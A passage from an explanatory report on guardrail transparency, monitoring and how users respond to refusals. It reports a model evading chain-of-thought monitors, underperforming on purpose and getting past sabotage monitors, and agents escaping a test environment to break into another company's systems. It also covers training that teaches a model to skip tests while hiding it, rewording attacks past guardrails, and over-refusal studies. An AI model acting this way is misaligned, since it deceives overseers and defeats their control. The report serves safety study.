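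In the first experiment, participants saw 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two were odd, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model's predictions for them were badly wrong.

People who saw the calculation with two inputs were best at guessing the model's predictions, which is half of what makes a tool transparent in the sense used here. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than other participants did when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's calculation were also worse at correcting its large errors on the unusual apartments than people who saw only its answer. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

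The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned only for people who received no warning that an apartment was unusual. Both results fit the researchers' suggestion that the details of the calculation had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that a prediction they had already guessed may have anchored their estimate.

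The participants were not engineers, and a price formula is much simpler than a guardrail's policy. But the remedies are easy enough for the clinic's developer to try. When she reviews blocked messages, she can decide whether each one should have been allowed before reading the guardrail's rationale. Her software can also flag messages unlike those in her test set, since a readable rule, like a readable formula, can distract her from an unusual case.

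### Experiments with explanations from language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations written by language models, with participants who were more like the clinic's developer. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that explains warnings from a security scanner. The scanner decides whether to raise a warning by checking code against written rules. A language model then explains the warning, but it can't change the code or issue its own verdict. The explanation therefore plays no part in the scanner's decision, but a developer can check it against the rule that triggered the warning.

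In an earlier study by the same team, 20 students and professionals compared a prototype of this tool with an ordinary scanner's messages. They rated the language model's explanations as clearer, and 13 preferred them, but they were no better at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms with the prototype than with the scanner's messages. The team developed the prototype into a first version of the tool, then redesigned it so that it had to look up the scanner's rule and read the relevant code before answering. The redesigned tool gave a short explanation first, with more detail on request.

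Twenty-four participants, ten of them software developers, used the old and new versions for 15 minutes each. The table shows what changed.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% |
| Proposed repairs that were right | 19% | 41% |
| Typical time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Only the usability difference was statistically significant. The improvement in repairs was large and close to significant (*p* = 0.069), so a larger study may confirm it. The test of judgement was too small to conclude much from, because most participants reached only two or three of the five warnings in each session. The versions differed in layout as well as content, and participants tended to credit the layout.

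Participants' trust in the tool's assessments hardly changed. In interviews, they said links to their own code helped them find and understand a problem, but they relied on their own reading to decide whether it was real. This caution seems healthy, given how readily the data scientists accepted false charts. Twenty of the 24 said the developer should make the final judgement. One warned that automatically repairing a false alarm could introduce a fault.

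Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) studied engineers who have to check thousands of explanations. They first interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, who said that automated scores have become a popular way to judge explanations and the default in industry. One admitted that his team checks only a sample of the results. The scores can also mislead. When a model wrongly described a cow and a sheep as living in a relationship that benefits both, one measure gave its explanation full marks because it mentioned both animals.

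The *ExCritique* tool lets an engineer filter explanations by several scores at once and see how each score came about. Sixteen participants, mostly doctoral students, had ten minutes to look for doubtful explanations or scores. They flagged 2.44 on average with the tool and 1.69 with a spreadsheet-like display of the same information. Nobody checked whether the flags were correct, so the tool may have helped participants find more faults or only made them more willing to object. Participants felt that they understood the explanations better with the tool, but their trust in the scores did not change significantly.

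Neither experiment involved a guardrail or a refusal. The closest result on auditing tools comes from AuditBench, where an AI investigator often received correct evidence but did not reach better conclusions. To test the question directly, researchers could give developers a guardrail with a known fault. One group would see only its verdicts, a second would also see rule numbers, and a third would see rationales as well. Researchers could then count how many developers in each group fixed the fault without letting new violations through.

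### What a developer needs from a supplier

Explanations of single decisions leave out much of what the clinic's developer needs to know. If another company makes her guardrail, she depends on that company's documentation for the rest.

| Information | How she could use it |
|---|---|
| Policy text | Check whether "dangerous substances" covers doses for animals |
| Version history | See whether the guardrail changed in the week the complaints began |
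| Error rates by category and language | Estimate false alarms on questions about medicines, or on messages in Polish |
| Thresholds | Compare the errors she would get at 0.70 and at 0.80 |
| Known failures | Test those cases before release |
| A way to reproduce a decision | Run the dog owner's message again under the same conditions |

The value of breaking down error rates by topic is easy to underestimate. Suppose a supplier tests its guardrail on 10,000 acceptable messages and reports a false-positive rate of 2%, or 200 false alarms. If 500 of the messages mention medicines, they might account for 105 of the false alarms, a rate of 21%, while the other 9,500 messages account for 95, a rate of 1%. The supplier's 2% would be correct, but the guardrail would block about one in five of a clinic's ordinary medicine questions.

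Breakdowns need enough examples to be useful. If the supplier tested 40 acceptable messages in Polish and wrongly flagged two, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A supplier should therefore publish the number of messages as well as the percentage.

To reproduce a decision, the developer needs the exact message, the policy in force at the time, the model version, the threshold and any other settings. The supplier has to keep the old version available, or at least record which version handled each request. If the guardrail is a reasoning model, the developer would also have to run the message several times.

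Suppliers may struggle to keep such records current. Deng and colleagues report that companies now document their models more consistently than they did before 2023, and that some engineers' performance targets include good documentation. But models change quickly, teams follow different standards, and it is often unclear who has to update a document. Some engineers worry that people now write documentation just to meet a requirement. A document written that way might list every test but leave out the latest changes.

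### What guardrail products provide

Three of the OpenAI products described earlier give the clinic's developer different parts of this information.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Custom Prompt Check | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The developer | The developer | OpenAI |
| What it can return | Verdict, rule number, rationale | Verdict, score, threshold, optional reason | Verdict and scores |
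| Adjustable threshold | Not in its standard formats | Yes | Yes, in her own software |
| Rerunning an old decision | She can keep a copy of the model | Depends on the model she chose | Depends on OpenAI |

gpt-oss-safeguard is the easiest to investigate, because she can store the model, the policy and the settings together. OpenAI also publishes several of its weaknesses, such as the loss of accuracy with each extra policy, and she could turn each of these into a test.

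Its accuracy figures are less useful to her. Each published F1 score summarises a whole collection of messages, so it can obscure a weak category, as the 2% did in the example. She also can't work out the false-positive rate from an F1 score alone, and she needs that rate to estimate how many customers the guardrail would block by mistake. Version labels can be uninformative too. She can't tell from "Version: 2" in Microsoft's catalogue whether the model's verdicts could have changed.

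An engineer who uses Custom Prompt Check knows the policy because she wrote it, but the result also depends on the language model she chose to apply it, so she should record that model's version with every decision. With the moderation service, she can't edit the definitions behind the scores, but she can tell that something has changed if the scores for a fixed set of test messages shift. Running these tests every week would take little effort and would partly make up for the missing version history.

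### Duties to inform under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide information of this kind to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Such a system must be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the supplier measured it, and the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks. They must also cover its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate, and how to collect and interpret its logs, where relevant.

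This covers several of the items the clinic's developer wants, though not a full version history or a guaranteed way to rerun an old decision. But Article 13 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amended Act postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Even then, an assistant that answers questions about pets would probably not be high-risk.

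Article 53 is more relevant to her. Since 2 August 2025, it has applied to companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the language model behind her assistant. Companies whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppliers must give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This information must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date and maximum input size, as well as the type and origin of its training data.

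That minimum doesn't include error rates by category or language, or the reward models and rules that shaped the model's refusals. A supplier can meet much of it with a product description. Article 53 also exempts most models released under a free and open licence from this duty, and the duty doesn't cover a classifier that only detects harmful messages, because that isn't a general-purpose model. The clinic's developer may therefore have a legal right to a description of her main model but not to her guardrail's false-positive rate. She would have to ask the supplier to put that figure in the contract, or measure it on the clinic's own messages.

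## What transparency costs in accuracy, speed and resistance to misuse

Once the clinic's developer has error rates for several guardrails, she can check whether the ones she can understand make more mistakes than the ones she can't. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that nobody should assume they do without evidence. Engineers often make this assumption because they think a model simple enough for a person to follow is bound to miss things.

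### Rudin's case for readable models

Organisations often use an opaque model for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, and add a second model to explain it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that the explanation can't match the opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

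She also doubts that most of these decisions need an opaque model at all. Her case is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past offences. On such data, she finds, simple and complex models often predict about equally well once somebody has prepared the data carefully. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that made both kinds of error about as often on records from Broward County, Florida:

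```
IF age 18-20 and male:                     predict arrest
ELSE IF age 21-23 and 2-3 past offences:   predict arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 past offences:         predict arrest
ELSE:                                      predict no arrest
```

The short list also makes a form less likely to contain data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of values wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

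CORELS puts an explicit price on readability. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases the list gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* at 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of cases to earn its place.

Reading a model can also lead to better predictions. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the mistakes they found in the data. This depends on somebody noticing the mistakes, though, and only four of the 11 data scientists shown the odd spike at age 38 noticed the mistake.

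Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable methods.

Rudin's argument fits some safety tools well. A refund's amount and a customer's ID are structured data, and in the tests of symbolic guardrails, agents finished at least as many tasks when readable code checked values like these. Messages are harder to check because they are unstructured text. Before a readable rule can use "asks for a harmful dose" as an input, a model, usually a neural network, has to classify the message. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

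The results for text are mixed. Probes limited to features that people can inspect were less accurate in the Barclays study, but the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder did slightly better overall than an ordinary one. Rudin's weaker proposal would therefore suit guardrails. A supplier could publish its classifier's error rates next to those of a plain word list on the same messages.

Her objection to explanations also applies to guardrails that read a policy and print a rationale. Nobody can read the model that produces the rationale, so in her terms it is an opaque model with an explanation attached. The rationale may still be useful, but her results for three-rule lists are not evidence that a guardrail can produce one without losing accuracy, speed or resistance to misuse.

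### When written reasoning is worth its cost

Na found that written reasoning added no accuracy when the categories were fixed. But in the deletion test by Li and colleagues, a model that reasoned was more likely to change its verdict when the rule behind it was removed. Both results can be right, because training can build a fixed set of categories into a model's parameters, leaving little to work out when a message arrives. A new rule isn't in the parameters, so the model has to compare it with the message, and writing down the steps may help. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve accuracy.

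*AdaGuard* offers a direct comparison. Researchers at the American bank Capital One trained one model that can reason about every policy it receives, none of them, or only those it predicts will be hard. They tested it on five standard safety collections and on policies from subjects kept out of training. The table also shows their results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at its three levels of reasoning effort.

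| Guardrail and setting | F1, standard tests | F1, unfamiliar policies | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.8% | 86.6% | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 90.0% | 88.2% | 11.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 90.8% | 88.2% | 7.5 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 91.2% | 86.7% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 90.6% | 86.6% | 22.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 82.8% | 77.7% | 63.0 s |

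Constant reasoning added 0.2 percentage points on the standard tests and 1.6 on the unfamiliar policies, but took more than four times as long. The pattern fits the explanation above, although 1.6 points is a small gain. DynaGuard-8B gained nothing from reasoning on the unfamiliar policies (79.6% without, 79.4% with), which is less surprising given that it often ignored the specific rule in the deletion test.

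More reasoning can also make results worse. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took nearly eight times as long as at low effort and scored nine points lower on the unfamiliar policies. Some of its very long answers may have hit a length limit before reaching a verdict, which would be a fault of the set-up. Either way, the clinic's developer should start at the low setting and move up only if her own tests improve.

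F1 scores on a fixed policy don't measure how well a guardrail adapts when a developer edits the policy. A fast classifier loses little accuracy if the policy's categories never change, but a developer who revises the policy every week may find a slower guardrail worth the extra seconds because its verdicts are more likely to follow the edits.

AdaGuard's third setting is meant to use reasoning only when it would improve the verdict. During training, whenever the model reasoned about a policy, the researchers also had it answer without reasoning and compared the two verdicts. The model earned 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, lost 1.25 if reasoning made a right verdict wrong, and earned 0.8 or 1 if the verdict was right either way. On unfamiliar policies, the trained model matched the performance of constant reasoning and took about two-thirds as long. However, because the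 model itself determines which cases are hard, it could classify the dog owner's question as easy and block it without giving the developer a reason, in the kind of case where she wants one.

### Reasoning only about flagged messages

A fast check can also screen everything and pass only its flags to a reasoning check, much as Anthropic's probe does with its classifier. Suppose the fast check costs 1 unit per message and the reasoning check costs 100. Reasoning about all 1,000,000 messages in the earlier example would cost 100 million units. If the reasoning check sees only the 10,940 flags, the cost is

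1,000,000 × 1 + 10,940 × 100 = 2,094,000 units

or about 2% as much. The saving depends on the ratio between the two checks. Kumar and colleagues put guardrails built on language models at typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. At a ratio of ten, the two-stage system would cost 11% as much as reasoning about everything. However high the ratio, the figure can't fall below 1.1%, the share of messages that the fast check flags.

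The developer can spend some of the saving on a lower threshold. The table uses the invented error rates from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Cost in units | Violations the fast check misses | Messages with a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about everything | 100,000,000 | no fast check | 1,000,000 |
| Fast check at 0.70, then reasoning | 2,094,000 | 50 | 10,940 |
| Fast check at 0.50, then reasoning | 6,094,000 | 10 | 50,940 |

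Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 sends 40 more violations to the second check and uses 4 million more units, or 100,000 for each additional violation. This still uses far fewer units than reasoning about everything.

The second check can only remove flags. Suppose it upholds 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. At the 0.70 threshold, the number of people wrongly blocked falls from 9,990 to about 500. But the system now catches 855 violations instead of 950, and misses 145 instead of 50.

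The arrangement also leaves 989,060 messages with no written reason, including the 50 missed violations. If somebody is harmed and asks why the guardrail let a message through, the log contains only a score below the threshold. The dog owner's message does have a written reason, because the fast check flagged it and the reasoning check then reviewed it. But that reason explains only the reasoning check's verdict, not why the fast check flagged the message.

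Reasoning about a random 1% of the unexplained messages would use nearly a million units and find half a violation on average. The developer would do better to check messages just below the threshold, since the 40,000 that score between 0.50 and 0.70 contain 40 of the 50 misses.

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI simplifies the first stage by having fast classifiers decide only whether a message concerns the subject. Its Safety Reasoner then judges whether the content is acceptable. In some cases this reasoning runs in parallel with the service, so users don't wait for it and OpenAI can still step in.

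OpenAI monitors its own agents in a similar way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes come first, then reviewer models read the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can go through the full record before a person steps in. In September 2026, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what had happened.

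### Error bounds without explanations

Even without a reason for every decision, a developer can ask what share of violations her guardrail misses and how sure she can be of the answer. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for answering these questions when a general-purpose language model acts as the judge. The model receives a prompt describing what to block and replies with one word, BLOCK or ALLOW. The paper's starting prompts tell it not to explain its decision.

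Engineers normally control how many attacks a model misses by moving a threshold on its score, but many commercial models return no score, so Jawad and colleagues vary the prompt instead. In the simpler of their two methods, a program writes 20 candidate prompts from one set of examples. The researchers run each prompt on a separate set and count the attacks it misses. From this count they calculate an upper limit on the prompt's true miss rate, and discard the prompt if the limit is above a target they chose beforehand. They then choose the remaining prompt that lets the most harmless messages through, or certify nothing if no prompt remains.

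For a prompt that misses *k* of *m* attacks, the upper limit is the miss rate at which so few misses would be an unlikely piece of luck:

P(*k* or fewer misses in *m* attacks, if the true rate equals the limit) = *β*

If the prompt misses nothing, this gives

limit = 1 − *β*^(1/*m*)

Suppose the clinic's developer tests a single prompt and accepts a 10% risk of being misled (*β* = 0.10). She needs to test it on 230 violating messages without a miss to claim that the prompt misses at most 1% of violations, and on about 2,300 without a miss to claim at most 0.1%.

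Testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the researchers divide the 10% among them and set *β* to 0.005. This makes small datasets nearly useless for strict targets. To meet a 10% target on a dataset with 149 attacks, a prompt may miss no more than five, or 3.4%. With 903 attacks, it may miss up to 67, or 7.4%. On the smaller dataset, the simpler method certified no prompt at this target for either judge model.

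The second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on its results. This could accidentally fit the prompt to the certification examples, so CRISP limits the information the search gets about them. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings for detecting prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), compared with eight for the simpler method. The table shows CRISP's results on instructions hidden in documents, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

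| Target | Attacks missed | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% missed | 1% | 78% |
| At most 20% missed | 14% | 85% |
| At most 30% missed | 18% | 89% |
| No target, original prompt | 38% | 93% |

The guardrail with the strictest guarantee therefore blocked more than one in five harmless texts. When the researchers re-split the same data 50 times and tried targets of 20% and 30%, no certified prompt exceeded its target.

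The guarantee depends on assumptions that a live service may not meet. The certification examples must be correctly labeled and drawn independently at random from the same population as future messages. The judge must remain the same model and always give the same answer to the same input. A new kind of attack, a different group of users or an update to the judge can invalidate the certificate.

The certificate also does not cover a person who keeps rewording an attack until one version passes. Jawad and colleagues tested this separately with 30 attacks and up to 100 versions of each. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through at least one version of about 80% of the attacks, while a CRISP prompt with a 10% target stayed at or below 7%. However, with the same judge and target, CRISP's prompt had blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main test, so it may have resisted the attacks partly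 by blocking a large share of all texts.

The limit is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on a particular topic or language. An engineer can't use it to learn why the guardrail blocked the dog owner's message, or whether it should have, because the certificate limits only the misses. She can read the certified prompt, but the judge's one-word answer doesn't show which sentence of the prompt mattered. To find out, she would have to reword the message and delete parts of the prompt, as before. The same calculation works for a complete two-stage system if she treats it as a single tool. It could then limit the share of violations among the unexplained messages, but it wouldn't identify which messages were violations.

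### What disclosure gives away

Publishing a system's rules and reasons helps honest people comply but can also help others avoid detection. Rudin replies that people can usually game a system only because its designers measured the wrong thing. If a credit score is well designed, someone who learns how it works and raises their score should also become a better borrower.

This reply holds for some safety tools, such as a rule that refunds above 50 pounds need a manager's approval, because a customer who knows the rule still needs the approval. It doesn't hold for a classifier that has learned to detect drug names, because someone who knows this can make the same request without using those names. How much disclosure helps people misuse a tool therefore depends on the gap between what the policy forbids and what the tool detects. Publishing the policy reveals little about that gap, while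 publishing scores, thresholds and highlighted words reveals much more.

Secrecy protects less than it might seem to, since the repeated attacks in the experiment by Jawad and colleagues succeeded when the only feedback was "allowed" or "blocked". A service may gain more from limiting repeated attempts than from withholding its reasons.

Revealing a model's full chain of thought also lets other developers extract its capabilities by training their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cybersecurity.

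Companies can reduce these drawbacks by disclosing different things to different people. The clinic could publish its policy and overall error rates, tell a blocked customer which rule applied, and show thresholds, scores and raw reasoning only to its engineers and auditors. The public would then have to trust the auditors about what it can't see.

### Training pressure on reasoning text

Developers can also make a readable explanation less reliable by training on it. Suppose a grader, a model that scores another model's work during training, reads the chain of thought and deducts points when it finds "I'll skip the tests and say they passed". The model can avoid the penalty by running the tests, or by skipping them without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Both earn the same score, so training may teach the model to leave out its plan and still skip the tests.

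OpenAI has admitted that graders accidentally scored reasoning text, which it had meant to hide from them, in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, looked at the evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

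Small guardrails can face a related pressure. When AdaGuard reaches a correct verdict, its reward depends partly on how another model rates its reasoning. This may produce better reasons, or it may only teach the guardrail to write reasons that the other model rates highly.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, an earlier study of the company's main models, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Another OpenAI post gives its conclusion in its title, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

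GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial".

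OpenAI says that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended on monitors reading the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

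The overview doesn't attribute the decline to graders. Outside experts worried more about Astra's design, according to Fortune (2026). Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a word. The experts were less concerned about Astra's own readability than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models no longer did any reasoning in words. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

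Guardrail makers are already moving reasoning out of words to save time. Besides LPG and their own LR-Guard, Islam and colleagues describe two others, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard. A standard that applied only to the main model would not cover these guardrails.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could usefully record which graders could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

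Outside auditors can check some of this without making it public. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that Redwood and METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

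OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors were not allowed to disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the auditors that it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

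## What a refusal message says and how users respond

The dog owner sees only a short refusal message, perhaps while his dog is ill, and none of the scores, rules or audits behind it. The clinic's developer can write that message herself or influence it through the assistant's instructions. Its wording may determine whether he phones the clinic, rewords his question or gives up.

### Five kinds of refusal

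A refusal can simply decline, cite a rule, give a reason, offer an alternative, or answer the part of the question that is safe to answer. For the question about how much ibuprofen is dangerous for a 12 kg dog, the five might look like this:

| Kind of refusal | Message | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | The assistant won't answer |
| Rule | "The clinic's rules don't let me state harmful doses of medicine." | Which rule applied, but not why it covers dogs |
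| Reason | "I can't give a figure because somebody could use it to harm a person." | Why the rule exists, and perhaps that he is under suspicion |
| Alternative | "I can't give a figure. If your dog has eaten ibuprofen, phone us now." | What to do, but not why he can't have the figure |
| Safe part | "Ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs and can damage the stomach and kidneys. Phone us now, even if he seems well. I can't give doses here." | The danger, what to do and what is missing |

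If the dog has already swallowed some tablets, the most important advice for the owner is to phone at once, and the first three messages leave it out.

Users can like a refusal message without understanding it, for instance because it is friendly and vague. They can also understand why the assistant declined and still not know what to do next. The main user studies have mostly measured whether users like the message, which is easier to ask about than whether they understand it or know what to do next.

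### Which refusals people prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot replies. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two prepared questions, such as how vaccines work or how to recover deleted messages from a phone. The researchers supplied a harmless motive for one question and a bad one for the other, such as reading someone else's messages. Each chatbot answered one question fully and refused the other, and each participant saw four kinds of refusal, once each.

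Three of the four were a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, and a redirection, which declines but offers something related. The fourth, which the researchers called "partial compliance", was a deliberately vague reply that stayed on the subject without mentioning that anything was missing. The table shows how much each kind changed people's ratings compared with a full answer, on scales of 1 to 7.

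| Kind of refusal | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| With explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

People preferred full answers, and the motive they had been given made almost no difference. Adding an explanation to a bare refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points but its helpfulness rating by only 0.6, which makes sense because the person still doesn't have the answer.

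Partial compliance did best on every measure, including transparency, even though it is designed to hide that the chatbot is withholding something. Participants rated how transparent the reply *seemed*, and a reply that hides an omission may seem to need no explanation. The clinic's version might be "Medicines affect dogs differently, depending on their size, age and general health." The owner might well rate this above an open refusal, but he might also conclude from it that his dog is probably fine.

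The experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike refusals. Many of the questions were so mild (one asked about the benefits of a balanced diet) that refusing them looked absurd. Participants were also role-playing, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in role.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of reply. These models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked bare refusals first when the user's motive was bad. The nine language models they tested also rarely used partial compliance. The researchers see the reward models' rankings as a fault in training because they push language models away from the refusals people like best. For questions about poisoning, though, a reward model arguably should give a lower score to a reply that hides what it omits.

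### Correct answers, false answers and refusals

A refusal can also spare the user a wrong answer, which may be worse than none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers in *When AI Says “I Am Unable to Answer”*. They had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group received nine correct answers and nine false ones. In the other four groups, two or four refusals replaced some of these answers, either with or without a reason. The reason given was that the system had found too little relevant information or had found conflicting information.

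In all four groups that met refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals. They were not simply fooled, because they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a scale of 1 to 5. They still preferred them to no answer. On the same scale, satisfaction with the refusals was:

| Refusals among 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
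|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal improved scores when refusals were rare, but when they were more frequent, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best of these scores is close to the bottom of the scale.

The reasons that raised people's satisfaction were made up. The experimenters had assigned them, and no system had looked for information and found it conflicting. A developer who tests refusal messages by asking users how satisfied they are won't find out whether the explanations are true.

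These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues. Half the replies their participants saw were refusals, far more than in either version of the later experiment, yet an explanation still raised satisfaction by 0.77 points on their longer scale. That increase is about 13% of the scale's range, compared with 17% for rare refusals and 4% for frequent ones in the later experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. In the earlier study, people saw one explained refusal, with a reason written for that question. In the later one, a single system used two stock reasons throughout, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice. They may have tired of the repetition as much as of the refusals. If so, the clinic's developer should worry about owners who receive the same sentence about harmful doses every time they mention a medicine.

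Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' overall ratings of the system. Sometimes refusing to answer also didn't lead people to rate the system's definite answers as more accurate. Participants with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones. The researchers warn that training on users' preferences could teach a model to guess. The preference data described earlier carry the same risk, since LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals.

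All of these refusals were about missing knowledge. When an assistant refuses for safety reasons, the user may also feel misjudged.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental-health professionals and 32 people who had turned to chatbots for emotional support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced refusals themselves. Both groups also rated cases the researchers had collected from news reports and Reddit, which lean towards bad experiences.

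On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals gave the refusals an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. That gap may be due to chance, since there were few participants and their answers varied widely. The interviews were more informative, with users describing feeling ashamed, as if they had brought up something improper. One user had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He felt patronised because he already knew that.

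Several users preferred refusals that described the system's limits to refusals that commented on the user's conduct. One praised the companion app Replika for replying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". That wording is kinder, but it is untrue if the company has forbidden the topic. "This assistant isn't allowed to give doses" also describes a limit of the system, and it is true if the company has forbidden giving them.

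The interviews also show how much the right next step depends on the person. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, later decided the chatbot had been right to send him for help. Another avoided the crisis line that chatbots recommended because she feared it would lead to a police visit. Professionals mostly supported referrals, although one said just giving a number could feel like the AI hanging up. She suggested asking the person to choose between phoning and texting. The clinic's "phone us now" message is useless when the clinic is closed unless it includes an out-of-hours number.

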